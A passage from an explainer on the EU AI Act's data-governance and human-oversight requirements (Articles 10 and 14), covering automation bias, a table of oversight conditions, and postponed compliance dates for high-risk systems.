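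The European Commission's *Article 10* text requires providers of high-risk systems to manage how they collect, label and clean their data. The data must be sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also look for harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", as they can in a retraining cycle. For example, a lender whose model learns from its own past credit decisions would have to check whether those decisions had distorted the new data.

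The European Commission's *Article 14* text requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

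| Condition for effective review | What Article 14 requires |
|---|---|
| Independent information | People must be able to understand and monitor the system, but only the biometric rule requires a separate check |
| Time | It sets no minimum |
| Authority to stop | People must be able to override the output and halt the system |
| A measured rate of faults caught and acted on | It doesn't require one |

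Article 14 also says that the people in charge should be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone is unlikely to be enough. In the DeepMind experiment, AI verdicts misled raters even though the screen warned them that the AI could be wrong. Because the article concerns systems in use, a company could provide a working stop button and still approve each new version without a serious review.

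Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was the lack of technical standards that explain how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards, on quality management.

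High-risk systems already on the market before those dates are generally covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The provision doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant change. A lender that retrains its credit model every month will need an answer before December 2027.
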